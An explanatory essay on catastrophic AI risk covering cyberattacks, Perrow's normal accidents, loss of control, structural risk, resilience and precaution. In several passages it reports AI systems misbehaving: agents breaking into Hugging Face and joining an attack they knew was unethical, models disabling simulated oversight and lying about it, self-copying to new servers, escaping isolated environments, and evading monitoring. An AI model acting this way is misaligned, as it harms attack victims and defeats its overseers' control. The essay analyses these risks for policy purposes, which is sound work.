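In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards against biological and chemical misuse to new models. Their tests hadn't shown that the models could help a novice make a weapon, but couldn't rule it out. As a precaution, OpenAI treated a version of GPT-5 as "High capability", although it had no definitive evidence that the model met that standard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections for a similar reason, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered one of the company's early warnings. Developers have since released far more capable models.

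**Cyberattacks** don't need a laboratory. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out an entire attack in the real world, and that agents couldn't reliably complete long sequences of steps. Much of this is now out of date. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

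An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has a three in ten chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 83%. The true success rate is uncertain after only ten attempts, and could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A failed attack on a real network may also alert the people defending it.

Defenders can use the same AI tools, and if they find a flaw first, they can repair it for every user. In the final of a competition organised by DARPA, the American military research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted by the organisers. But an attacker may need only one of the flaws it missed. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders lack a standard way to check the quality of AI tools, which discourages hospitals and power companies from using them. Attackers have less reason to care if a tool sometimes breaks things. Some developers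 restrict certain products to vetted organisations, which could give defenders a head start until attackers get an equally good model.

The evidence that AI can help with a cyberattack is stronger than the evidence that it can help make a biological weapon. But a cyberattack is usually easier to recover from, because the victim can reinstall its software, as Maersk did, while nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release.

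### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

A large accident usually requires several things to go wrong at once without an attacker causing them. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have such accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are *interactively complex*, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't quickly understand. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have little chance to intervene.

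One of Perrow's main examples was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators thought it was closed and reduced the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted.

Neither property is enough by itself. A university is complex, but people usually have weeks to fix a problem before it affects anyone else. A dam can fail very quickly, but engineers understand fairly well how dams fail. A company that runs hundreds of AI agents could have both properties, because the agents act quickly, share tools and may influence one another.

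Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents by making a system more complex. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to software that protects computers from attack. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. An AI monitor with permission to stop other programs could fail in much the same way.

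Loosening the coupling between systems, for example by releasing updates in stages, can limit the damage from an accident. Suppose each company that installs a faulty update to an AI agent loses $2 million before anyone notices the fault. If the developer sends the update to 1,000 companies at once, the loss is $2 billion. If the developer sends it to ten companies first and notices the fault during a one-day wait, the loss is $20 million. But the same wait means that an urgent security repair reaches most companies a day late.

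Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems make contradictory demands on their operators, who need freedom to improvise because the system is complex but must also follow strict procedures immediately because it is tightly coupled. Other, more optimistic researchers studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which avoid serious accidents for years at a time, and credited their safety to training, backups and a habit of reporting mistakes. These views are hard to test against each other because a long safe record could mean either that good management works or that the accident hasn't happened yet.

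Even if Perrow is right that some accidents are inevitable, they needn't be disasters. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time. Perrow's theory helps explain why safeguards fail together, but the damage depends on what people have connected to the system.

### What a loss of control would require

Bengio and colleagues define *loss of control* as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition doesn't require harm. An agent that copied itself to rented computers and only earned enough money to pay for them might be impossible to remove, yet hurt nobody. By this definition, the Hugging Face attack wasn't a loss of control, because OpenAI could contain the agents once it knew what they had done.

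A serious loss of control requires several conditions to hold at once. Evidence about some of them has changed quickly since the *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026.

| What would have to be true | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system tends to act against people's intentions | Existing models sometimes do, but it is unclear whether this foreshadows worse behaviour | OpenAI's agents joined an attack that they recognised as unethical |
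| It can evade oversight | In laboratory tests, models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it | METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from OpenAI |
| It can work alone for long periods | Agents fail at longer tasks and lose track of their progress | METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more |
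| It can survive attempts to shut it down | A model copied itself to new servers in at least one laboratory study, but models can't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers | Agents have escaped isolated environments, but OpenAI could still stop them |
| People give it the opportunity | This depends on its permissions, its access and how critical the systems around it are | AI companies use agents for a growing share of their own research |

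The United Nations panel's statements in July 2026 are mainly relevant to oversight and long periods of independent work by AI. Its co-chair pointed to "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour". Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) adds that the panel found that the complexity of tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months, and that safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies disclose.

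Experts disagree widely about the danger. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Multiplying the chances of the separate steps to disaster could understate the risk, because the steps may be linked. If five steps each had an independent 50% chance, all five would happen about 3% of the time. But greater capability could make a system better at evading oversight, working alone and surviving shutdown. If those three steps always happened together, the chance of all five would be 12.5%.

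Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to measure the risk in 13 models. They scored each model's harmful motives, dangerous capabilities and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the scores. The product correlated at 0.84 with how often the models did something harmful without detection in simulated scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini did this more often, which suggests that developers can make a model safer without making it less capable. However, the researchers built the scenarios from the same factors as the scores, so some correlation was likely.

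No one can check such a score against a real case, because a serious loss of control has never happened. That is a fairly weak reason to doubt the risk, since AI agents that can complete hours of work have existed for less than two years. Even if the chance of a disaster were 10% a year, there would be an 81% chance of getting through two years without one. We would also expect no disasters if the chance were zero. Waiting for a clear case would be dangerous because, as Huang and colleagues point out, people may recognise a loss of control only when it is too late to reverse.

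### Harms with no single culprit

An AI disaster might also happen even if nothing malfunctions and no one wants it. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe call this *structural* risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argue that people who look only for accidents and misuse can miss how a technology changes everyone's incentives.

For example, AI might become very good at finding hidden missiles and submarines. Countries with nuclear weapons might then fear losing them in a surprise attack and keep them ready to launch at shorter notice. People would then have even less time to think during a false alarm like the one in 1983, even though every AI system had worked as intended.

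Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her, but to avoid erratic movements, Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving. Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace this partly to competitive pressure on the engineers, which a better sensor wouldn't have removed.

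Bengio and colleagues describe how people could lose control gradually, by relying on AI so much that they can no longer do without it. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of using it. A hospital could probably reverse this with training. Retraining would be much harder after 30 years, when few doctors might remember how to work without AI.

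The legal definitions miss harms like these because there may be no single incident. But "structural risk" can be too broad to be useful, since almost every disaster has economic and political causes. The idea is most helpful when people use it for causes they can change, for example by agreeing on how nuclear forces use AI or by making all developers follow the same safety rules.

### Preparing to recover

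In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They doubt that developers can prevent misuse by controlling the model alone, because a model often lacks the information to recognise misuse. For example, a persuasive email could be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud. They would put more of the defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems.

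Resilience protects against several kinds of failure. An offline backup protects a company from a criminal, a faulty update and an out-of-control agent. People can agree to make one without agreeing on which of these is most likely.

Preparing to respond and recover works less well when harm spreads faster than people can act. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. This was extremely fast, but the pandemic had already killed millions of people. Better preparation could have saved many of them, but probably not all. In the worst case, people may permanently lose control of AI and be unable to recover.

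This is a good reason to combine resilience with restrictions on dangerous capabilities. Restricting access to a model for six months may not stop misuse permanently, but it gives companies time to fix their software. The restriction is much less useful if they don't make those fixes.

### Small chances of irreversible loss

People who favour precaution argue that even a small chance of an irreversible disaster can justify a large cost. Suppose testing a new model for another three months costs $5 billion in delayed benefits and halves the chance of a disaster. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the delay is worthwhile on average when the original chance is above 1%, because half of 1% of $1 trillion is $5 billion. If it would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, the delay is worthwhile when the chance is above 0.01%.

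The case is stronger than this calculation suggests because nobody can undo the disaster. A developer that delays a model can still release it later, when it knows more about whether the model is safe.

This argument has limits, because if we can make the imagined loss as large as we like, almost any chance of it will justify almost any sacrifice. The same reasoning can also count against delaying AI. For instance, AI might help develop a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic, and the deaths of people waiting for it would be irreversible too.

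The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because we have no record of similar events and no tested theory to calculate it from. In the example above, reasonable people could believe that the chance of a $100 trillion disaster is one in 1,000, which would easily justify the delay, or one in a million, which would not.

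A precaution also has to work. If one company waits three months while its rivals release equally dangerous models, the delay may reduce the risk very little. Some precautions are themselves hard to reverse, such as giving one government control over the world's most powerful computers. Testing backups or reporting near misses takes so little effort that it is justified even if the chance of disaster is very small. A long worldwide halt to AI development would need much better evidence, including evidence that governments could enforce it.
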